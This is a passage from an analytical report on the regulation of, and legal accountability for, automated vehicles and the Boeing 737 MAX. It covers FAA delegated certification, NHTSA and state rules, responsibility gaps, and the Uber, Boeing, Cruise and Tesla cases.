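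That finding shows that the correction did not end the problem, but not how much it helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then is much longer, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped sharply. To judge the remedy, NHTSA would need to compare incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the change.

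Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it, and schools close for the summer. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, has also said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*). Even if both statements are true, they do not show whether the recall worked.

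On 12 January the car stopped for the bus as it should have, and drove on only after a remote worker in Michigan wrongly told it that the signals were off. If other late incidents happened in the same way, the software correction may have worked as Waymo said it would. New software for the car would not by itself fix problems with the training, workload or camera view of the staff who assist it.

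## Regulators: delegated certification, voluntary rules and later reforms

NHTSA cannot judge Waymo's school-bus remedy without data that Waymo holds. The FAA similarly depended on Boeing when it approved the 737 MAX, although it had far more power than NHTSA, since no airliner may carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design. Arizona, by contrast, had almost no binding rules to enforce when Uber was testing there in 2018, regardless of what the company told it about its cars.

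### How delegated certification works

The FAA approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which means the design meets the applicable safety rules. US law allows the agency to delegate parts of the checking to qualified people outside government. At Boeing, a unit of company employees does this work on the FAA's behalf, and a small FAA office oversees it.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, is the most useful account of how delegated certification worked for the MAX. The FAA commissioned the review from 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led them. They found about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office, of whom only 24 were engineers. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing programme.

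Boeing and the FAA divided the approval of the MAX into 93 certification plans. According to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by a panel that the Secretary of Transportation appointed, the FAA at first kept 58 plans and delegated 35. It delegated more as the project went on. The international reviewers found that the FAA at first kept approval of the safety documents on MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both crashes, but later delegated it to Boeing.

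The FAA also treated the MAX as a modified version of the 737 it had certified in 1967. Under this procedure, the manufacturer has to examine only its changes and whatever they affect. The reviewers concluded that this works for separate changes but not for their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew. MCAS needed an examination of its combined effect because it connected a sensor, a computer and the tail, and relied on the pilots to notice if something went wrong.

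### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

Democratic staff of the House transport committee spent 18 months on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report's language is harsh, but the staff had about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. The records include a June 2013 Boeing email about a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older function, the speed-trim system. Describing it this way would avoid stricter certification requirements and effects on pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

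Boeing designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail about four times as far. The international reviewers found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension.

Insurance Journal (2020), reporting on a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, says that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about MCAS's larger range but that Boeing had not pointed out the changes to the agency's certification engineers. The official who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals had approved this for a much weaker version than the one Boeing was building, and told investigators that nobody had mentioned the change.

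An FAA engineer who tried to check MCAS would have had trouble, because its description was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. Boeing kept the assumptions behind its hazard assessment in internal papers and sent the FAA only a summary, which arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

It's hard to say how much of this was deliberate. The 2013 email shows that Boeing wanted less scrutiny, but the documents may have been scattered just because engineers kept revising the files of an old aircraft. The FAA's offices also failed to share what they knew.

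The delegated staff did not make up for these gaps. In 2016 one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, as happened in both crashes. According to the House committee's staff, he raised this inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA. Boeing's procedures required such employees to try to settle problems within the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only about technical points, and had to submit a summary afterwards. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on these employees.

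### The hazard grade and the three-second pilot

The "major" grade that Boeing gave an unwanted MCAS activation applied only to normal flight. In a less usual part of the aircraft's flight range, it used the stricter grade "hazardous", with its limit of one failure in 10 million flight hours. The international reviewers describe how Boeing met the stricter limit. It multiplied the probability of a failure by one in 1,000, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in that part of its range at the time:

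1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

By this calculation, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would satisfy a limit of one in 10 million. The "major" limit for normal flight, one in 100,000, was already stricter than one in 10,000, so the higher grade did not make MCAS more reliable. The reviewers objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard industry practice.

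The reviewers also questioned the assumption behind these grades that pilots would respond within three seconds. The figure came from FAA guidance, and they could not determine its basis. It dates back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

The same three seconds determined how far out of trim the aircraft had to be in one of the certification tests. Boeing tested it at 0.6 degrees, which is how far the tail moves in that time at the pilot's normal trim speed of 0.2 degrees per second. At MCAS's speed of 0.27 degrees per second, the tail would have moved 0.8 degrees, and a full MCAS activation moved it 2.5 degrees.

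Boeing had its own evidence that three seconds was optimistic. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". A full activation would have finished in that time. The House committee's staff call it inexcusable that Boeing kept this from the FAA, but acknowledge that no rule required the company to share it. The result was a good reason to test more pilots, although one slow response does not prove that most would be slow.

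### Why the MAX kept flying after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on using the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure, as a U.S. House of Representatives (2019) briefing paper explains. The directive did not ground the MAX or require a new design.

The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, 22 months after certifying the aircraft, and never finished the write-up, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. The same article says the agency had also estimated the MAX's risk at 2.68 deaths per million flight hours. A House hearing in December 2019 made public another result of that analysis, that without a correction the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Over several decades, that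 is one every two or three years, so waiting some months for new software may have looked tolerable, but the Ethiopian crash came little more than four months after the first.

The FAA had some reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions. Indonesia's preliminary report contained no analysis, and investigators had not yet recovered the cockpit voice recorder when they wrote it. But the directive relied on pilots recognising the fault and carrying out a procedure, and a crew had just failed to do so. The international reviewers also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the hand wheel, so anyone who rehearsed the procedure there would not have discovered that the wheel could be too heavy to turn.

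The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. HSToday reports that the inspector general later found the FAA's steps after the crashes followed its procedures for assessing risk. This finding is a limited defence of the FAA because the same review, according to Airliner Watch (2023), also found that the guidance behind those procedures had not changed for over a decade and that the agency lacked quantifiable data on human factors.

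### The case for delegation

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed that they had followed the established process, but found that the FAA had still come out of it with a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The House committee's staff took the two crashes of a compliant aircraft model within five months as proof that the rules themselves were inadequate.

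Delegation has a practical justification. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA would need hundreds more specialists to replace them. Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work, and the international reviewers said the extent of delegation does not by itself make aircraft less safe.

The Special Committee also cited the fall in deaths on US airlines, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence for delegation because 1996 was an unusually bad year, and better training, air traffic control and equipment all helped afterwards. Both MAX crashes also involved foreign airlines, so the US figure excludes all 346 deaths.

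The committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer, and reported that the experts consistently said no. Many of these experts worked for Boeing, the FAA or other parts of the industry, and the committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". The international reviewers examined the certification documents and found that the FAA had applied some newer human factors requirements only partly, or not at all. They believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS.

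On this evidence, the FAA's ignorance of what was in the plans it delegated matters more than the share it delegated. An agency can reasonably let a manufacturer check the strength of a seat bracket, but it should not let the manufacturer judge whether pilots will compensate for a flawed design, because the manufacturer saves money if the answer is yes.

### The 2020 certification law and its effects

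Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions address what went wrong with MCAS:

| Problem with the MAX | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| The FAA delegated safety documents without knowing Boeing's assumptions about pilots | The FAA must validate assumptions about human factors before delegating the review of critical design features |
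| The FAA's documents did not describe the final version of MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that act without a pilot's command |
| Boeing employees who represented the FAA worked under pressure | The FAA approves these employees individually and gives them advisers, and managers may not interfere with their work |
| The review of a modified aircraft missed combined effects | The FAA must work with other countries on revising the procedure |

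The later reforms have been slow. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted them all. The office still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on modified aircraft, and the other is to establish written procedures for the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, whose official had not known about the stronger version of MCAS.

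Boeing's influence also appears to have outlasted the crashes. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation, prompted by whistleblower disclosures, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Those tests were meant to check the assumption about reaction times that had proved wrong. Republicans controlled the committee, so House Democrats were not alone in criticizing the FAA's independence.

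The technical remedy was sounder. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues that emerged from the crashes and describes repeated tests of new software that uses both flight control computers at once. Regardless of the simulator results, the new software made the aircraft less dependent on a pilot's reaction time.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it. This was a production failure, so it is weak evidence of how the FAA now certifies designs, but it raised the same question about whether the agency can detect problems inside Boeing. A month later, an expert group that the 2020 act had created reported that Boeing's new arrangements had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against the employees who represent the FAA. A later audit found weaknesses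 in how the FAA oversees production of the 737 and 787, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

Nobody can yet say whether the law has made new designs safer. Fatal design errors are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence of improvement. A better early test would be whether FAA engineers now challenge a manufacturer's assumptions before the design is final, and how often the manufacturer changes the design as a result.

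### Arizona's rules for test cars

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. An automated test car with an operator on board does not fit this division neatly, because software drives the car while a person is supposed to supervise it.

In 2015 Arizona's governor issued an executive order that allowed automated cars on public roads. The only condition on the automated driving was that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct it if necessary. On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash, a second order required operators of cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met federal standards, were insured and could bring themselves to a safe stop. The state had no process for checking these statements, and operators could submit them up to 60 days after testing began.

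Uber always had someone in the driver's seat, so it did not have to submit anything. Arizona in effect accepted a person behind the wheel as a sufficient safeguard, without asking how Uber trained or supervised that person. The NTSB named the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash.

Eight days after the crash, the governor had Uber's testing suspended. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, however, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. The board compared the state with two others:

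| | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to test with an operator | None | Compulsory | Voluntary, but all six companies testing there had one |
| Review of the company's plans | None | The state may ask for more information before deciding | The state asked all six for more information before approving them |
| Operators | No special conditions | Special training | Above 25 mph (40 km/h), a second operator or enhanced training |
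| Testing with nobody inside | Written statement, unchecked | Separate, stricter permit | Not allowed |

Pennsylvania wrote its guidance partly in response to the Tempe crash. The guidance might not have prevented the crash, since a company could still use a single operator at 45 mph if that person had extra training. But it would have made Uber explain how it dealt with inattentive operators, 18 of whom it had caught using phones.

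The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing these risks, and have experts evaluate it. The board also admitted that no comprehensive study had tested whether such state rules improve safety. They can even do harm: California makes companies report how often their systems disengage, and critics point out that a company could improve its figures by letting the software continue when it should hand over control.

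### Voluntary safety reports

NHTSA had no standard for automated driving systems in 2018. US carmakers certify their own compliance with existing federal standards, so NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. Federal standards did not require Volvo's emergency braking, so the car still met all of them when Uber's system disabled it.

NHTSA offered guidance instead. In its 2017 policy, it listed 12 safety topics, such as how a system detects objects and what it does when it fails, and invited companies to publish a self-assessment covering them. Companies did not have to write one, and NHTSA did not evaluate those it received. It only encouraged companies to consider whether monitoring the operator was "reasonable and appropriate". By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, whereas 62 had permits to test in California. Uber published its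 first self-assessment more than seven months after the crash.

The NTSB recommended in 2019 that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It then asked the NTSB to classify its reply as an acceptable response.

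NHTSA's concern about measurement was reasonable. There was no agreed test for whether software detects pedestrians well enough, and a poorly chosen one could have pushed companies towards the wrong design. But a reviewer doesn't need such a test to notice that a plan omits jaywalkers or relies on one unsupervised operator. Pennsylvania's officials had found something missing or unclear in all six applications they received. The difficulty of testing also does not explain why companies should be free to submit nothing.

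### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

The same disagreement appears in the board's advice on partly automated cars. NHTSA had also declined to check in advance whether manufacturers confine these systems to suitable roads. Sumwalt told the Senate that Tesla had argued such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. SAE International's definitions give Tesla some support because they do not require such limits to be enforced at Level 2, so only a binding rule could have settled the matter.

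After the two Ford crashes of 2024, the NTSB (2026) closed several old recommendations to government and issued new ones:

| Earlier recommendation | Outcome by April 2026 | New recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: define the data that automated cars must record, and use it as a benchmark for new vehicles | Closed as unacceptable | Require new Level 2 cars to record alerts, faults and whether each system was available and switched on |
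| 2017: require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven with automation on | Closed as unacceptable | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes |
| 2020: develop standards for driver monitoring and make them compulsory | Closed as acceptable, though no standard existed | Require monitoring that counts repeated short glances and detects a phone held in the line of sight |
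| 2022: require new vehicles to detect alcohol impairment | Repeated | None |

The board also asked the Transportation Department for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including a maximum speed based on what each system can do. That would address the high-speed hands-free cruising in the Ford crashes. Guidelines are not binding, so a manufacturer could ignore the speed limit.

"Closed as acceptable" means only that the board was satisfied with NHTSA's efforts, so counting closed recommendations overstates the board's influence.

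### Federal crash reporting and later policy

The largest federal change for automated cars is an order NHTSA issued in June 2021, which requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or automated driving systems. NHTSA can use the reports to open defect investigations. The order required Cruise to report the dragging in San Francisco. In 2025 the agency loosened the order by exempting some less serious crashes from reporting and giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious.

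The reports are more useful for finding individual problems than for comparing companies. Some manufacturers learn of far fewer of their crashes than others, and NHTSA does not learn through the order how many miles each company's customers drive with automation on. Without the mileage, it cannot tell whether a company with 100 crashes has a dangerous system or a widely used one. The NTSB's 2017 recommendation would have provided the mileage data.

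In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a national programme in which companies running automated cars would submit to independent assessment. This came closer to what the NTSB had wanted in 2019, but participation would have been voluntary. The Department of Transportation's policy framework, published that April, concentrated on removing what the department considered unnecessary obstacles, including standards written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals. Updating those standards makes sense, since a car without a driver does not need a driver's mirror, but it does not establish whether the software drives safely.

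### China's rules on driver assistance

China's quick response to the fatal Xiaomi crash covered more than advertising. In April 2025 its industry ministry also restricted testing unfinished features on customers and tightened control over software updates that affect driving. Control over updates matters because an update can change a car's behaviour overnight, as Waymo's did around school buses.

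That September the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it planned to apply from 2027. The draft covers performance tests, data recording and checks that drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. The NTSB has asked for similar requirements in the United States. China can impose such requirements before a car goes on sale because its government approves each model, whereas NHTSA has to write a general standard and then rely on manufacturers to certify that their cars comply.

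Adopting rules quickly does not show that they work. A ban on the word "autonomous" in advertisements does not change a system that lets drivers look away, and a closed-track test may not include the roadworks a car meets on a motorway. To find out whether the rules help, researchers would need Chinese crash figures from before and after they took effect, along with the distance driven under automation.

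### Do light rules save lives?

The strongest argument against stricter rules is that human drivers kill so many people. Sumwalt told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, and that most of those deaths could be traced to human error. If automated cars turn out to be much safer, more people will die the longer stricter rules delay them.

The number of lives lost to a delay depends on how many automated cars are ready. If they drove 1% of all miles and had half the death rate of human drivers, they would save about 183 lives a year at the 2018 level of road deaths, so a month's delay would mean about 15 more deaths. If they drove half of all miles, it would mean about 760. In 2018 the cars were prototypes that drove far less than 1% of miles and had not been shown to be safer than human drivers. Asking Uber to submit a safety plan and wait a few weeks for an answer would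 have led to almost no additional deaths.

The argument becomes more persuasive as the technology improves, but it counts mainly against long bans and slow approvals. It is much weaker against compulsory crash reporting, which would help show whether the cars are safer. Light rules can also cause delays. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash, and Cruise never recovered from its failure to disclose information to its regulators.

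## Who is held to account after an accident

Uber paused its testing and Cruise's robotaxi business ended, but neither event settled who should answer for the people their cars hit. The York framework gives the Tempe crash as its example of an *accountability mismatch*, in which the law can hold none of those responsible to account. The example is weak because a court did convict the safety operator over that crash, though she had less say than almost anyone else in how the car worked.

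### Control and knowledge

McDermid and colleagues argue that moral responsibility for an action requires control over it and knowledge of its likely effects. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) traces both conditions to Aristotle and adds that ignorance is no excuse if it results from negligence.

Here is how four people connected with the Tempe crash measure up.

| Role | Control | Knowledge |
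|---|---|---|
| Safety operator | Could brake or steer at any moment, but only if she was watching | Knew about the phone ban, but perhaps not which hazards the software handled badly |
| Software engineer | Could change how the car predicted paths and delayed its brakes | Knew how the software worked, but perhaps not how little supervision the operators had |
| Executive | Could restore the second operator, order video checks or stop the tests | Could find out that 18 operators had broken the phone ban, but perhaps did not know the software's weaknesses |
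| State regulator | Could have asked for a safety plan before testing began | Knew almost nothing about Uber's arrangements, because Arizona did not ask |

The regulator has the weakest excuse of the four for not knowing, since it could have obtained much of the missing information with a single letter to Uber. The engineer and the executive are harder to judge because each may have known only half of what made the arrangement dangerous. It was the company's job to combine what they knew, which is a reason to hold it responsible even if neither employee deserves much blame.

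The operator's responsibility depends on what she could realistically have done. UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* applies Kant's principle that "ought implies can" to people who supervise machines. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if people cannot watch an uneventful road closely for hours, an employer cannot create that duty by contract. The operator could, however, have left the television show on her phone switched off, so she was responsible for that distraction. It is less clear that she was responsible for any lapse that would have happened without it.

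### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and a user who ignores the manual can fairly be blamed. But if a machine keeps changing its own behaviour, Matthias wrote, "no one has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, so blaming the maker or the user would be unjust.

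Burton and colleagues accept that such gaps exist and trace them to the design stage. They describe a *semantic gap* between what designers intend and what they specify. "Don't hit pedestrians" is a clear intention, but an engineer has to turn it into rules about what counts as a pedestrian and where that pedestrian will go next. The car may handle situations the rules leave out in ways nobody intended, which weakens the control condition. If nobody can explain the software's decision afterwards, that weakens the knowledge condition too.

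As a partial remedy, Burton and colleagues propose *reflective equilibrium*, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. Engineers, lawyers and people with experience of city driving would judge specific awkward cases, such as whether a car may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. They would compare those judgements with their general principles and revise both until they were consistent. The makers would then have decided how the car should behave, and could answer for the decision. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address changes made after the design stage.

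The usual reply to Matthias is that responsibility in these cases is spread among many people, not absent. Ryan et al. list software developers, data scientists, suppliers, service providers and regulators, all of whom contribute to a system's safety. Porter, Ryan and colleagues say only that responsibility gaps "arguably" arise.

The crashes fit the reply better than they fit Matthias's argument. MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers had written, and it did not learn. Uber's software used machine learning to classify Elaine Herzberg, but people had written the rules that discarded her earlier positions and delayed braking. People also wrote the rule that made the Cruise car attempt to pull over. Matthias's gap could become more important as companies train a single network to do the whole driving task, because there may then be no human-written rule to trace an accident to.

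Spreading responsibility creates a different problem, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Ryan et al. make a similar point about operators who compensate for unpredictable software and then take the blame for outputs they did not create.

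If Matthias is right, nobody can fairly be blamed for a crash. Elish expects somebody to be blamed anyway, usually the person who was closest to the controls.

### Who pays the victim

Compensation is a separate problem, since an injured person needs money whether or not anyone deserves blame. Burton and colleagues explain it using English law. If a delivery firm's driver carelessly injures a cyclist, the firm has to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself, under a rule called *vicarious liability*. If the firm replaces the driver with a machine, this rule no longer applies, because a machine is not a legal person and cannot commit a civil wrong. The cyclist then has to prove that the firm itself was careless, or else sue the manufacturer.

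Suing the manufacturer was difficult under the law as Burton and colleagues described it in 2019. A manufacturer could escape liability if the defect arose after it had supplied the product, which is a serious obstacle when the product keeps learning. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Software delivered over the internet might not count as a product.

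This matters for safety. Suppose a firm's human drivers carelessly injure ten people a year, and the firm pays each victim £100,000, or £1 million in total. The machines that replace the drivers injure twelve people a year, but only four of them can prove that the firm was at fault. The firm now pays £400,000, so it has saved £600,000 a year by switching to a more dangerous system.

Burton and colleagues want the law to be "tech neutral", so that switching to a machine neither raises nor lowers a firm's liability if the risk stays the same. They would treat the machine as a person only to make whoever uses it liable for its mistakes. A court would then have to decide what counts as carelessness in a machine. Comparing it with a careful human works well for the Cruise collision, where it would excuse the first impact but not the dragging. The right standard is less obvious when the machine's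 sensors are better than human senses. Uber's car detected Herzberg in the dark with plenty of room to stop, and it would be odd to excuse it because a human might not have seen her.

### Tempe: one conviction

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in a one-page letter that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She also thought the video of the collision probably did not show events accurately. She recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and returned the case to Maricopa County.

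McDermid and colleagues contradict themselves about this decision. They write in two places that Arizona found Uber had no case to answer, and in a third that the state said Uber did have one. Polk's letter shows that the first version is closer to the truth, although "found" is too strong, because one county prosecutor decided not to charge the company and no court considered the question.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported. Insurance Journal's *No Criminal Liability for Uber in Fatal 2018 Arizona Self-Driving Car Crash* (2019) reports that police called the crash "entirely avoidable". In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. Prosecutors charged nobody else. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

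Vasquez's case closely resembles Elish's crumple zone, but Elish had in mind people with little control over the machine, and Vasquez had a working brake pedal. Her sentence was also light for a case that began with a homicide charge. The outcome was still lopsided, because nobody at Uber or in the state government had to explain their decisions to a court.

It isn't clear that this was an accountability mismatch either. The family could sue Uber, which is presumably why they got a settlement. Polk may have concluded that Arizona had no criminal offence that fitted what Uber did, or that the evidence for one fell short. Only the first would be a gap in the law, and she did not specify in her letter which it was.

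### The dispute over probable cause

In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the Tempe investigation, Green agrees with nearly everything in the NTSB's report except its choice of probable cause. The board explained at length that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, then named the operator's poor monitoring as the probable cause and listed the failings of Uber and Arizona only as contributing factors.

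Green suspects that the board was following an old convention in transport safety, under which the last event before an accident is the probable cause and earlier ones are contributing factors. Under that convention, the person at the controls will nearly always be named the probable cause. Green compares this with a widely quoted US statistic that human error is involved in 94% of crashes. The figure counts crashes in which the driver had the last chance to prevent the collision, which doesn't mean the driver caused it.

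Green would ask instead who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Vasquez had a few seconds, whereas Uber had months, a large budget and decades of published research on vigilance.

The criticism of the convention is persuasive, and it applies to the two Ford crashes, where the board's probable causes also start with the drivers. Green's own test is less convincing. Green uses it to conclude that Herzberg was probably the major cause of her own death, because she could have waited as long as she liked before crossing. But a car that can't cope with a pedestrian crossing in the wrong place isn't fit for a public road, even if she could have waited.

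Green also calls the operator's behaviour inevitable, which goes too far. Loss of vigilance explains why someone looking at the road might miss a pedestrian. It doesn't explain why she was looking at a phone. (Green notes that Vasquez said she had been using a work messaging app, while the police and the NTSB concluded that she was watching a show. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between the two accounts.)

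The NTSB's findings are not supposed to assign blame, so in principle their wording should not matter outside the agency. Nothing shows that it influenced the grand jury that indicted Vasquez the year after the report came out. But it can't have helped her that the most authoritative account of the crash in effect named her first.

### Boeing and its pilot

The federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026) describes the US Justice Department's case against Boeing. In January 2021 the department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, it filed a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which Boeing admitted responsibility and the department agreed to drop the charge if the company kept its promises. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, but only $243.6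 million was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to airlines.

The charge concerned what Boeing had told its regulator. No criminal court examined the decision to rely on one sensor or the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds.

Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the FAA group that decided what pilots needed to know. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how far they had extended MCAS. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud.

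Boeing had therefore admitted to a deception for which no court has convicted any individual. This is possible because a company can admit facts in a settlement that a prosecutor can't prove to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. The outcome is still unsatisfying. Forkner may have been a candidate for the crumple zone, but the jury acquitted him, and prosecutors did not try anyone more senior.

In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an effective programme for preventing fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the deal, according to Fortune (2025). On 29 May 2025 the department reached a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. The new deal was worth $1.1 billion, including fines and compensation for families, as Bloomberg Law's *Boeing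 Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025) reported.

O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to reject it, Insurance Journal reported.

Some of the victims' families had been fighting the agreements since 2021. A court found in 2023 that the department had broken the law by not consulting them about the first agreement, because the department had wrongly believed that people killed in the crashes did not count as victims of the crime. The families never received a remedy for this violation. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2023 that their challenge was premature, and on 31 March 2026 that it was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement. The Fifth Circuit also held that it had no power to review whether dismissing the charge was in the public interest.

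Boeing's breach therefore made the first agreement impossible to challenge. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer complained that their challenge had gone from being too early to being too late. In April the families asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling lets companies exploit a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

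Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, never faced criminal charges. He and the company are defending a lawsuit over Boeing's share price, brought by investors who say they were misled about the aircraft's safety. In May 2026 an appeals court agreed to review whether those investors can sue as a group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Wins Review of Investor Class Status in 737 Max Lawsuit* (2026).

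### Cruise's false report

In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Together with its penalties from California's utilities commission and NHTSA, this comes to about $2.1 million. All three penalties were for what Cruise told regulators or left out, rather than for the accident itself, in which one of its cars dragged a woman along the street.

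Boeing's case followed the same pattern, which arises because prosecutors choose the case they can prove. A false report is easier to prosecute than a bad design because it has a date, an author and a true version to compare it with. Dozens of people contribute to a bad design, most of them with a sensible reason for their part of it.

### The verdict against Tesla

A civil jury, unlike a criminal court, can divide responsibility by percentage. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

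In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards against the company as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

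Tesla had a serious defence. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he knew he was supposed to be watching the road. The jury seems to have accepted much of this, since it assigned him two thirds of the responsibility, but it did not accept that his fault cleared Tesla of responsibility.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending and argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The argument has some merit, because a jury decides after a crash what the design should have been, and the next jury may decide differently. But Tesla had warning, because the NTSB made its recommendations on road limits and driver monitoring in 2017, more than a year and a half before this crash.

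Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million. Even the full amount is roughly one day of Tesla's revenue. One verdict of this size will not change how the company designs its cars, but the dozens of similar cases that Electrek reports are in progress might.

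### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

American courts work out who was responsible after each crash, while Britain has tried to decide this in advance. Under a 2018 act, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Burton and colleagues call this an ad hoc solution because it doesn't cover any autonomous machines other than vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the insurance arrangement and adds rules about who is responsible for the driving itself.

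| Who | What they answer for |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer | How the car drives itself, and whether it remains safe and legal to use |
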